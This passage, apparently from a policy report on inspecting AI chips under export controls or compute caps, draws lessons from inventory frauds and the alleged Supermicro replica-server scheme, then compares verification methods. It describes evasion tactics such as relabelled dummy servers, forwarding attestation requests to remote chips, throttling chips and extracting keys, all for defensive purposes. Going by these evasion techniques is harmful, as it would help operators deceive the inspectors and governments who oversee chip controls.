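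Stones are easy to tell from nickel, which is about three times as dense. After the discovery, warehouse staff in several countries checked tens of thousands of bags, weighing and scanning some and kicking others to feel for metal, and found no further problems. This is the only case in this section in which an ordinary sample would have been far too small. At two tonnes a bag, 54 tonnes is 27 bags, and a random sample of 60 bags from the exchange's whole stock would have had only about an 8 percent chance of including at least one of them. A 95 percent chance would have required opening about 2,000 bags.

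### Stores named in advance

Phar-Mor was a chain of discount drugstores based in Youngstown, Ohio, whose president, Mickey Monus, set prices too low to make a profit. The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) explains how the company hid an early loss of $12 million. Executives divided the loss among 129 stores and added about $93,000 to the recorded inventory of each. Coopers & Lybrand, which also audited MiniScribe, had won the account with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. It checked inventory at only four stores and told Phar-Mor months in advance which stores it would visit.

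*Ghost Goods* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) reports that executives fully stocked the stores the auditors would visit and assigned the false inventory to the others. The article gives the chain's total as 300 stores, but the chain reached that number only later.

Secrecy mattered more than sample size in the Phar-Mor audit, which covered four of 129 stores. If only half the stores had contained false inventory, a secret random sample of four would have had about a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them, and nearly every Phar-Mor store had some. Naming 40 stores in advance would have made the fraud more expensive, because the company would have needed enough real goods to fill all 40, but it could still have kept the false inventory in the other 89.

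Phar-Mor also inflated the prices it used to value its inventory, which even an accurate surprise count would not have caught. Its books might value a six-pack of Coke at $2.30 when the stores sold it for $1.98.

By the time the company collapsed in 1992, it needed half a billion dollars to cover its losses. Inventory accounted for only part of this, with an overstatement that the American Bankruptcy Institute puts at more than $50 million. An investment firm sent in its own accountants in 1991 before putting $200 million into the company, and they didn't find the fraud either.

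A travel agent accidentally exposed the fraud at Phar-Mor. Monus was diverting the company's money to a basketball league he had started, and the agent received a Phar-Mor check for the league's travel. She showed the check to her landlord, a Phar-Mor investor, who took it to the chief executive. The auditors then started asking new questions, and the company's accounting manager explained the rest of the fraud to them.

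A lawyer for Coopers & Lybrand argued that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and that fraud is very hard to detect when senior managers set out to deceive the auditors. That is partly true, but it doesn't excuse telling the client where the auditors would be. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the failure cost the firm more than $300 million in civil judgments.

### Altered count records

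Crazy Eddie was a chain of electronics stores in and around New York City. Its managers inflated inventory by larger amounts each year, as Eddie Antar, who ran the company, and his brother Mitchell admitted when they pleaded guilty in 1996. Ackerman (1998), in *SEC v. Antar*, the judge's ruling in a related case, lists their admissions:

| Fiscal year | How they inflated the inventory | Approximate amount |
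|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Overstated the stock in the warehouse | $2 million |
| 1986 | Falsified count sheets | $10 million |
| 1987 | Falsified count sheets | $16 million to $18 million |
| 1987 | Borrowed goods and included them in the count | $25 million |

In 1985 even the $2 million increased reported pretax income by almost a fifth.

Sam E. Antar, a cousin who was the company's chief financial officer, blames the auditors for making this easy. He writes on White Collar Fraud that in 1986 and 1987 they didn't attend the counts at many stores, leaving employees to count alone. He says they also left behind a key during the last audit, which gave the company access to their papers. Antar helped run the fraud and has admitted lying to the SEC, so his criticism of the auditors deserves some caution, although Ackerman found his trial testimony truthful. The admissions about the count sheets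 don't depend on his account.

The borrowed goods, by contrast, were really in the building. An auditor could have attended every count, opened every box and still recorded $25 million of stock that the company would soon have to return. In 1986 the company also took delivery of about $2 million of goods just before the year ended and arranged for the supplier to put a later date on the invoices, so the count included the goods but the accounts left out the debt for them.

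The family lost control of the company in 1987. New managers took over after a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes, and found that stock was missing (Antar, 2011, *The Crazy Eddie Fraud*). When government investigators asked for the old count records, the company destroyed evidence. The auditors had never made copies, according to White Collar Fraud's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Crazy Eddie Fraud*. In 1990 the SEC won a judgment of about $73 million against Eddie Antar, and a court later sentenced him to 82 months in prison.

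The SEC complaint accuses some of MiniScribe's managers of breaking into an auditor's trunks to raise the auditors' own figures on inventory lists. If someone raises the test counts in an auditor's papers to match a false final list, the auditor will take the match as evidence that the list is right.

The later criminal case also centred on a false count. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Dellinger, Keeney and Watson, describes how the chairman, Q. T. Wiles, learned of the shortage, or "inventory hole", in October 1987 and joined others in inflating the count and hiding this from the auditors. The company's annual report then gave its inventory as $85.2 million. Standard Chartered Bank relied on the false reports when it extended $90 million of credit, and it lost $30 million. Wiles was sentenced to 36 months and the former finance chief to 24. An appeals court later reversed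 one conviction for each man but upheld their convictions for securities fraud.

A company can also falsify the count without touching the auditors' papers. The Journal of Accountancy describes managers who follow the auditors around, note which items they test, and afterwards add false stock to the items they didn't, so the test counts still match the final list. A chip inspector can prevent this by collecting the operator's finished count for a row of racks before choosing which servers in that row to test. Inspectors should also send copies of the count out of the country each evening if they can, because a state is better able than MiniScribe was to get at papers kept in a hotel room.

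### Why larger samples would rarely have helped

Most of these failures were what auditors call nonsampling risks, which have little to do with sample size. Most involved failing to recognise a fake or lacking proper access to the goods and records. The inspectors at Bayonne never took their own measurements, and staff at the Rotterdam warehouse didn't look inside the bags. MiniScribe's auditors failed to protect their papers, and Crazy Eddie's auditors reportedly missed many of the counts. Independence was also a problem, most obviously at Allied, which paid the company that certified its oil.

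Phar-Mor comes closest to a sampling failure, because the auditors visited so few stores. But the company knew months in advance which stores they would visit, so even a larger sample announced that early wouldn't have been random in any useful sense.

These five cases don't show how often inventory counts fail. People remember them because the frauds were large and eventually came to light. Hardly anyone hears about it when an auditor finds false stock at the first count and the company corrects its books, and nobody hears about a fraud that never comes out.

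These cases show how such frauds come to light once the first checks have missed them, and they give chip inspectors reason to worry. None of the four company frauds ended because an auditor noticed something wrong at a count. Allied ran out of money, MiniScribe and Crazy Eddie got new managers, and Phar-Mor paid a bill from the wrong account. A state-run data center doesn't have to make a profit, and outside shareholders can't vote its managers out. The stones in Rotterdam came to light because somebody bought the bags, but an operator with fake servers can avoid selling them.

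Insiders may not speak up quickly either. At Phar-Mor, at least three people in the finance department knew about the fraud and kept it going. One of them, the controller, told the documentary makers that he stayed silent partly because he feared physical harm. Employees of a government hiding chips would have more to fear.

### What the fraud standards recommend

Auditing standards now include measures against many of these tricks. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud, suggests observing inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations, and counting at all locations on the same date. It also suggests counting at or near the end of the reporting period, which leaves less time to manipulate the figures between the count and the period's end. During the count, the auditor might examine the contents of boxes more rigorously, test the purity of liquids (perhaps with a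 specialist's help), and keep copies of the count sheets.

The auditor should also look out for "hollow squares", which are stacks of boxes built around an empty space. A stack six boxes wide and six deep seems to have 36 boxes in each layer, but a hollow one may have only 20. Anyone who counts the boxes along two sides and multiplies would then overstate the stock by 80 percent. Counting server cases and multiplying by eight chips per case carries a similar risk, because some cases may not be full.

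The same advice on inventory already appeared in AU 316, the predecessor of AS 2401. The PCAOB lists AU 316 as effective for audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2002. An amendment for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010 barely changed it.

The international fraud standard, ISA 240, has a similar list. In the Australian edition, the AUASB's *Examples of Possible Audit Procedures* adds that auditors can check the calibration of scales, measuring devices and scanners. The easiest way for chip inspectors to follow this advice is to bring their own scanners. The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts.

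These measures would have helped in some of the cases more than others:

| Case | Unannounced visits | Counting all locations on one day | Opening and testing contents | Keeping secure copies of count sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | A little | Partly | Yes | No |
| MiniScribe | A little | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| LME nickel | No | No | Yes | No |
| Phar-Mor | Yes | A little | No | A little |
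| Crazy Eddie | Yes | A little | No | Yes |

Unannounced visits would have helped most at Phar-Mor, which relied on knowing where the auditors would go. At Crazy Eddie, they would have made it riskier for employees to falsify count sheets at stores where they expected no auditor. They would have helped less at Allied, where De Angelis's men would have had no time to pump oil between tanks, but the tanks of water with oil on top were already in place. Surprise would not have made the bags of stones easier to detect either.

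Measuring all of Allied's tanks at once would have stopped the company from showing the same oil twice, but it would not have detected the water in them. A simultaneous count at MiniScribe would have made it harder to hide missing stock through fake transfers between subsidiaries, which the SEC also alleged. It would have helped less at Phar-Mor, where employees could still have recorded any count they liked at stores the auditors didn't attend.

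Auditors can detect false contents by opening containers, but only if they open the right ones. Doing so would have exposed the stones at once, but it would have exposed MiniScribe's bricks only if the auditors had gone to the distributors. It would not have helped at Phar-Mor or Crazy Eddie, where the false stock existed mainly on paper or the goods were real.

Copies of the count sheets would have helped most at Crazy Eddie and MiniScribe, if the auditors had kept them somewhere safe. Copies in a trunk at the company's offices would have been as vulnerable as the originals.

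The larger gap in the standards concerns when to use these measures. The PCAOB presents them as examples of what an auditor might do after identifying a fraud risk, but an auditor who trusts the client may never identify one. The Journal of Accountancy suggests that this happened at Phar-Mor, where the auditors may have assumed that such a successful company had no reason to cheat. Chip inspectors should use all of these measures routinely. Governments send inspectors because an operator might be cheating, so the inspectors don't need a separate reason for suspicion at each site.

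Even the full list would have missed Crazy Eddie's borrowed goods. The PCAOB suggests sorting the count by serial number to find items that the company counted twice, but borrowed goods appear only once. To catch them, an auditor without an earlier list of serial numbers to compare would have to return unannounced a few weeks later and ask to see the same goods.

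## The dummy servers shown to chip inspectors in 2025

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China and filling warehouses with replicas to convince inspectors that the real servers were still there. All three worked with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers with Nvidia accelerators. Inspectors checked one buyer three times between late 2024 and December 2025. The indictment is probably the most detailed public account of an attempt to deceive chip inspectors, although most of it is still unproven.

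### The buyer

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors call the buyer only Company-1, but Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) places it in Bangkok. According to prosecutors, Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China without the required US export license. The third man charged, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

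Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026), which draws on the indictment, suggests the rush was to beat new US export restrictions due to start on May 13. Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The same customer had brought in $99.7 million in all of Supermicro's 2024 fiscal year. An auditor would want to know why it took five times as much in about three weeks, and where all the servers were.

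The published figures are in dollars, so the number of servers can only be estimated roughly. The Next Web (2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips sell in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price. If Company-1 paid about $500,000 per server, it bought around 5,000 servers containing about 40,000 accelerators. The servers in this case used older chips and were probably cheaper, so the actual number of servers may be higher.

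### What the three men have admitted and denied

Prosecutors filed the indictment in federal court in Manhattan on March 17, 2026, as case 1:26-cr-00100-ER, and the court unsealed it two days later. Only Sun has admitted any crime.

| Defendant | Alleged part in the inspections | Plea | Next court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Helped remove holds on shipments | Not guilty, April 1, 2026 | Trial in March 2027 |
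| Chang | Arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped stage the replicas | None, still at large | None |
| Sun | Staged the replicas and met the Commerce Department's officer | Guilty, October 8, 2026 | Sentencing on September 8, 2027 |

Reports give different dates for Sun's plea because he entered it on a Thursday and the filing became public the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment charged each man with only three counts, none of them obstruction. Sun has a deal with prosecutors, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the details of any cooperation remain undisclosed.

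A guilty plea admits the crimes charged but not every detail in the indictment, and Sun's plea proves nothing against Liaw. *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported Liaw's denial in April. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) explains that the court postponed his November trial after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro, some of which might help the defense. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

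### The three inspections

Supermicro's compliance team, which is supposed to keep its products from forbidden buyers, had doubts about Company-1. As the orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

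For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff. If that is true, the visit tested nothing, because Chang controlled what the company learned from it.

Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Gerut reports that Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and included 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and went on placing new orders days later.

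The 2,107 figure therefore comes from a man reporting that his own deception had worked. It is also unclear whether the figure was meant to cover everything Company-1 had bought by then. By the rough estimate above, the buyer ordered more than twice that number over the two years.

In December 2025, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are at their declared location. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the August replicas. They unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to them and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered questions.

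One possible reason for changing the labels is that the officer had asked about servers other than those in the August audit. If so, the same replica stood in for two servers within four months.

It is less clear whether the December deception worked. Liang (2026) wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the scheme "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". But Supermicro looks less careless if the government was fooled too. The Department of Justice describes only an attempt to pass the inspection. Since the August auditor was allegedly absent, the December visit may have been the only time an independent inspector looked at the replicas. It would be useful to know whether the officer opened any boxes.

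Reports also differ on the number of replicas. Gerut's March article put it in the hundreds, while the Department of Justice and *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) put it in the thousands. The word "hundreds" does appear in the department's announcement, but in an FBI official's remark about real servers that went to China. The version from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead. That fits the money involved better, because even 900 servers at $500,000 each would total only $450 million. "Thousands" is the better figure for the replicas, and it is consistent with Sun's 2,107 units if nearly all of those were fake.

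### How the standard tests would have gone

If an honest auditor had stayed in the warehouses throughout the August audit with the manufacturer's own list of serial numbers, a full count would have produced the expected total, because the people arranging the replicas knew how many to provide. The inventory would also have passed the book-to-floor and floor-to-book tests, because the stickers in the building would have matched the list. This assumes that Sun's crew made no mistakes with the labels, but they had time to check their work.

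A larger sample wouldn't have revealed that servers were missing, even if an auditor had scanned all 2,107 labels, because a replica with the right sticker passes a label check every time.

If the auditor had looked inside the servers, a small sample would have been enough to expose the scheme. If every unit was a replica, opening one would have sufficed. If half were replicas, a random sample of five would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one, and if only a tenth were, a sample of 29 would have had a 95 percent chance. Two people could probably open 29 servers in a day, and they would learn far more than a team that scanned labels for a week.

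Some warning signs could have been found in the paperwork without a visit. Auditors routinely compare a customer's purchases with the previous year's and look closely at large transactions just before a deadline. Company-1's purchases in the spring of 2025 were unusual by both measures. The compliance team seems to have noticed the growth, since it held up shipments, but it mistakenly accepted the inspections as an answer. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed in May, described the alleged set-up as a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance function apparently did not detect. An inspection that clears a smuggler can do more harm than no inspection, because it removes a reason to stop selling.

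### What might have exposed the warehouses

The August audit would have been much harder to fake if the inspector had been there. A manufacturer can send two people from different offices and forbid them to accept hospitality from the customer. It can also require photographs that record the time and location, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. These would show head office whether its auditor had been in the building, but not whether a server was real.

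The officer who came in December was presumably in the warehouse, so attendance alone might not be enough. A replica in a genuine box with a genuine label may look perfect from the outside. The officer would have had to take a unit out, open the case and look for the eight accelerators. Plugging it in would also have helped. A warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run an AI server at full load, but the small management computer inside normally starts as soon as the server has electricity. One server that doesn't start may be faulty, but if five in a row don't start, the operator needs to explain why. A more careful cheat could build replicas with working electronics, so inspectors also need ways to tell whether a responding chip is genuine.

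The inspectors should also have asked why the servers were in boxes. At $500,000 each, 2,107 servers would have cost about $1 billion, and chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out, so a company that wanted to use them would have a strong reason to install them. There can be an innocent explanation, such as an unfinished data center, but then the inspector can ask to see the data center. At 10 kilowatts each, the servers would need about 21 megawatts, plus cooling, and a building with that much power is much harder to fake than a stack of boxes.

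Supermicro's staff may well have asked this question, which would explain the false leases. An inspector who gets a lease in reply should visit the address on it, or write directly to the landlord and the electricity company.

Less notice would have helped too. Nobody can assemble 100 workers, forklifts and thousands of replicas in an afternoon. An unannounced visit in August might have found three half-empty warehouses, or a crew sticking labels on boxes. A surprise visit would have been less effective in December, because the replicas already existed and two people could relabel a few fairly quickly. Even then, the inspector could have asked for the surveillance footage from the days before the visit. An operator might delete it or refuse to hand it over, but that would give the inspector a reason to open more boxes.

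Supermicro and BIS could also have caught the reuse of the replicas by sharing what they had seen. If the August auditor had put a numbered seal or a discreet mark on each unit and given BIS a list of the marks and matching serial numbers, the officer in December might have found a unit with an August mark and a new serial number. A real server has no reason to change its serial number. This would have required an honest auditor in August and a manufacturer willing to share its audit records with the government.

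Sun allegedly posed as "Michael". The officer could also have taken the simple precaution of checking everyone's identity and asking to speak to the engineers who would install and run the machines. A lawyer can reasonably attend an inspection but is a poor source on what the servers are for, and technical questions are harder to answer for someone who has never had working servers.

### A staged site visit in Taiwan

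On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges against nine people over another alleged diversion to China, involving 130 servers with B300 chips. According to Focus Taiwan, they include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and the head of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. The Nvidia manager, also named Chang, is not the fugitive in the American case. Eight face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and the ninth faces charges in a related case about a distributor's money.

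The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. An attempt to move the other 56 failed, and they are still in Taiwan. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager.

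The inspection in this case came before the sale, so replicas seem to have been unnecessary. Supermicro's Taiwan arm sells only to buyers that have passed checks by its own staff and Nvidia's, and orders of eight or more servers require an in-person visit. According to The Next Web, prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager and one of the Supermicro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center and concealed that Flying Tiger, the supposed user of the servers, had never leased enough space there for the hardware. The manager then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

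The visitors may have seen a working data center, but they needed to establish how much of it Flying Tiger was renting. At four servers to a rack, 130 servers fill 33 racks, and at 10 kilowatts per server they draw 1.3 megawatts. Knowing this, a visitor could have asked which racks the company had leased, counted them, and checked the lease to see how much power it was entitled to. These checks take less technical skill than spotting a fake server, and they would expose a buyer who had rented three racks for show.

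Asking the landlord might not have been enough, because one of the people charged was a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data center space. If the inspector's only contact at the landlord is someone the buyer introduced, a reassuring letter may come from another member of the scheme. The inspector would do better to find the landlord's contracts or billing department independently.

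Even the best visit before a sale can only show that a site is ready for servers, not that the servers will go there. Supermicro delivered the servers in three phases, so an inspector could have made a second check after the first delivery to see whether those servers were installed and running. The company could have held back the rest until the site passed.

The prosecutors treat the manufacturers more as victims than as accomplices. They said in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) that the defendants knew about the two companies' "rigorous internal control procedures" and colluded to get around them. Supermicro had already reported in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that it had been cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities for several months. But controls that look rigorous can still fail if they depend on a few employees' reports and those employees lie.

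The profits help explain why such schemes keep appearing. If a B300 server sells in China for nearly double the American price, diverting one can earn close to $500,000 before expenses. That would cover the wages of a crew like Sun's, with 100 workers at $100 a day each, for more than a month. Inspectors should therefore expect smugglers to spend heavily on deceiving them.

### What has changed since

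Supermicro cut ties with the three defendants in the American case and appointed DeAnna Luna as acting chief compliance officer. In its April update, it described a review of its trade compliance program under its general counsel and a separate investigation for the independent directors. The company has published little about how it now inspects customers.

That investigation ended in August, and Supermicro (2026) announced that it had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew about the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, and the board adopted all the recommendations for improving export compliance. The announcement doesn't list those recommendations, so customers and governments can't tell whether Supermicro's auditors now arrive unannounced, open boxes, or travel without the salespeople who handle the account.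 The statement that compliance staff "acted in good faith" is hard to reconcile with the allegation that one of them spent the August audit being entertained by the customer.

After Supermicro's auditor EY resigned in 2024, a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. The 11 transactions were a sensible place to start because they had already been questioned, but they weren't a random sample, so finding nothing wrong with them is weak evidence about the company's other sales. The 2026 investigation was broader. It covered the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who bought restricted products, but Supermicro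 hasn't explained how it selected those customers.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced any change to its post-shipment checks in response to either case. Avellar and Grunewald's suggestion that inspectors test whether equipment works remains a proposal. BIS has too few officers to count the stock in every warehouse, but an officer already at one could open three randomly chosen boxes in about an hour.

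## Checking that a counted chip is genuine and that the records are true

If an inspector scans a fake server's label and counts the server as genuine, a larger sample can't correct the mistake. This is a nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB says in AS 2315 that good planning and supervision can make such risks negligible. That may be true for an accountant reading invoices, but it seems too optimistic when an opponent builds fakes to pass the inspector's test.

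The sampling formula is easy to adjust for this. If D of the N servers on a register are fake, and the inspector recognises a fake with probability r, each check finds one with probability r × D/N. The chance that n checks find at least one is then about

1 − (1 − r × D/N)^n

With 400 fakes among 10,000 servers, the results are:

| Chance of recognising a fake (r) | Chance that 74 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
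|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 74 |
| 50% | 78% | About 150 |
| 10% | 26% | About 750 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

An inspector with limited time should therefore consider how many fakes a test would expose per hour. Suppose 4 percent of servers contain fakes. Reading a label takes one minute and exposes 1 percent of fakes, while opening a server takes 30 minutes and exposes 90 percent. In ten hours, the inspector could read 600 labels, for a 21 percent chance of finding a fake, or open 20 servers, for a 52 percent chance.

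Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats each fake as an independent chance of detection. Fakes from one workshop will probably share flaws, so an inspector who misses one may miss them all. If there is a 10 percent chance that the test works on this type of fake, and otherwise it never does, 74 checks will succeed less than 10 percent of the time. Checking all 10,000 servers would raise that only to 10 percent.

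### Five checks on a selected server

Inspectors can choose from five checks, which generally become more expensive and intrusive further down this table:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it may expose | Which accelerators support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | Somebody attached the expected label | Serial numbers and the layout of the hall | All |
| Opening the case | The right number of boards, with the right appearance | Cabling and any custom hardware | All, after a shutdown |
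| Reading the serial number electronically | Something returned the expected number | Running programs, if the inspector asks for a full report | Nvidia's data center chips; others vary |
| Checking the chip's cryptographic identity | A genuine chip with authentic firmware responded | Firmware and driver versions | Nvidia's H100 generation and later |
| Running a measured workload | Hardware of at least the expected speed responded | Little, if the operator clears the memory first | All for speed; identifying individual chips is experimental |

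The label on a server's case identifies only the server. According to Nvidia (2023), each of its accelerators has a printed serial number and bar code, but in a server these are inside the closed case. Opening the server would expose empty slots and crude replicas like those in the Supermicro case, but not necessarily a dead board under a convincing heat sink or a real board of the wrong kind. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 cards reported that they showed no signs of tampering apart from some unexpected warranty stickers, but that electronically they returned the device number of an H100 with a different type of connector.

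The inspector can read a serial number electronically with Nvidia's driver tool or, on many servers, through the small management computer. According to Nvidia's manual for the tool, the number is unique, can't be changed and matches the printed one. A full report from the tool can also list running programs and show how busy the chip is, so an operator may reasonably object to it. The inspector can ask for the serial number alone, and an inspection agreement should specify the exact command.

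This check can be fooled, because anyone who has read the serial number from a label can write software that returns it. The inspector can make this harder by starting the server from a drive that both sides have already examined, with the operator's drives removed. A cheat would then have to alter the server's built-in software or hardware.

### How a chip proves its identity

A cryptographic check relies on a secret that the operator shouldn't be able to copy. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains how this works on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia fuses a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate, a signed file that links the key to the company. The inspector's software first checks a chain of five certificates, from the chip's own up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the operator's software supplies a false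 one. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The chip then produces a report on its firmware and settings and signs it with a second key derived from the fused secret. The inspector's software checks the signature and compares the report's measurements with reference values from Nvidia. The request should include a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the operator can't replay an old report.

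Nvidia says that a pass proves the hardware is genuine and running authentic firmware. It doesn't prove that the chip is in the server in front of the inspector. A dummy could forward the questions over the network to a real H100 in another country and return its answers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's mechanism doesn't cover a machine's physical location. An on-site inspector can guard against forwarding by unplugging the server from the operator's network and connecting it to a laptop that holds the necessary certificates and reference values. The inspector should test all eight accelerators and compare their certificates with those from other servers and sites to see whether the same chip has appeared twice.

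A pass doesn't prove that the board is original either. The forum reply points out that someone could remove an H100 chip from one type of board and solder it to another, and the chip would still pass if it worked. This hardly matters for a compute cap, because the inspector cares about the chip.

A more serious worry is that someone could extract the secret key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design these features to resist advanced physical attacks, and that specialised microscopes and ion beams might recover the keys. A smuggler is unlikely to do this for thousands of chips, but a state might. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* adds that the system's security is hard to verify because its design is proprietary and it lacks public specifications. That would be a particular concern for an inspector from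 a country that distrusts Nvidia.

Only some chips and servers support this check. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that Nvidia introduced its confidential computing features with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so A100s can't be checked this way. On Hopper and the newer Blackwell chips, the features also require particular Intel or AMD processors in the server. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also list compatible firmware for the H200, H20 and H800. The H20 and H800 matter to export inspectors because Nvidia made them for China.

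Newer chips can be checked more easily through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia offers its customers. It can check the identities of Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation every day, but it offers only monitoring for Hopper chips. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* shows that Hopper chips can still go through the same individual check as Blackwell ones, so an inspector can test a Hopper chip such as the H100 without the service. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data about how the chips are running, which a government operator might refuse to share. Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily avoid Nvidia, because Intel's service passes the chip's evidence to Nvidia for checking.

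The electronic checks work only after somebody unpacks the server and plugs it in. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald write that remote location checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

### What a short workload can show

A timed calculation tests the chip's speed, which software can't easily fake. The inspector chooses random inputs, disconnects the network, runs the calculation and checks the answer. A task that takes an H100 ten seconds would take an A100 about thirty, so the test would expose A100s that an operator had declared as H100s.

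A test workload is much less useful under a cap, where the operator wants a powerful chip to look weak, because it shows only the chip's minimum performance. Nvidia's driver tool lets an administrator lower a chip's clock speed and power limit, so an H100 could pass for an A100. An identity check wouldn't help, because an inspector wouldn't expect an A100 to have the features the check needs. The inspector would have to open the case and look at the boards.

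Workloads might also identify individual chips, even without secret keys. Tee and Happel wrote a program in which different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the parts reach the counter, which serves as a fingerprint. The inspector supplies a random number that changes the race, so an old result can't be reused. Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs for each of two random numbers. A single 2.9-second run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent.

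These are good results for a small test, but inspectors can't rely on the method yet. Somebody would have to record each chip's fingerprints before sale, or inspectors could record them on a first visit for chips already in use. Tee and Happel haven't established whether fingerprints stay stable after a chip has been moved or has run at different temperatures, or whether an opponent could simulate them. At an honest site with 156 servers of eight chips each, an error rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 15 false alarms, so inspectors should repeat the test before treating a mismatch as serious.

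Tee and Happel intended the fingerprint for remote location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to reply. They warn that an operator who speeds up the calculation could use the time saved to hide the chip's distance. Cutting 1 percent from the 2.9-second calculation would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel to a chip about 2,900 kilometres away and back. The method would be safer on site, with the network unplugged.

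Inspectors will probably use quick checks on many servers and thorough ones on a few. If they do, they should report separately how many servers received each kind of check. Suppose they read the labels on 74 servers but open only 20 of them. If the 400 fakes have perfect labels, the chance of finding at least one is at most 56 percent, and reading the other 54 labels does not raise it. The inspectors should also choose which servers to open only after the operator has presented all 74.

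### What specialists can add

Few accountants can tell a diamond from cubic zirconia, so when a jeweller's stock is a large part of its assets, the auditor may hire a gemmologist to examine some of the stones. An assayer can measure the gold in a bar, and a laboratory can identify the chemical in a drum. The auditor still has to choose the items, keep control of any samples on the way to the laboratory, and consider whether the specialist is competent and whether the specialist has ties to the company. The auditor also remains responsible for the audit opinion.

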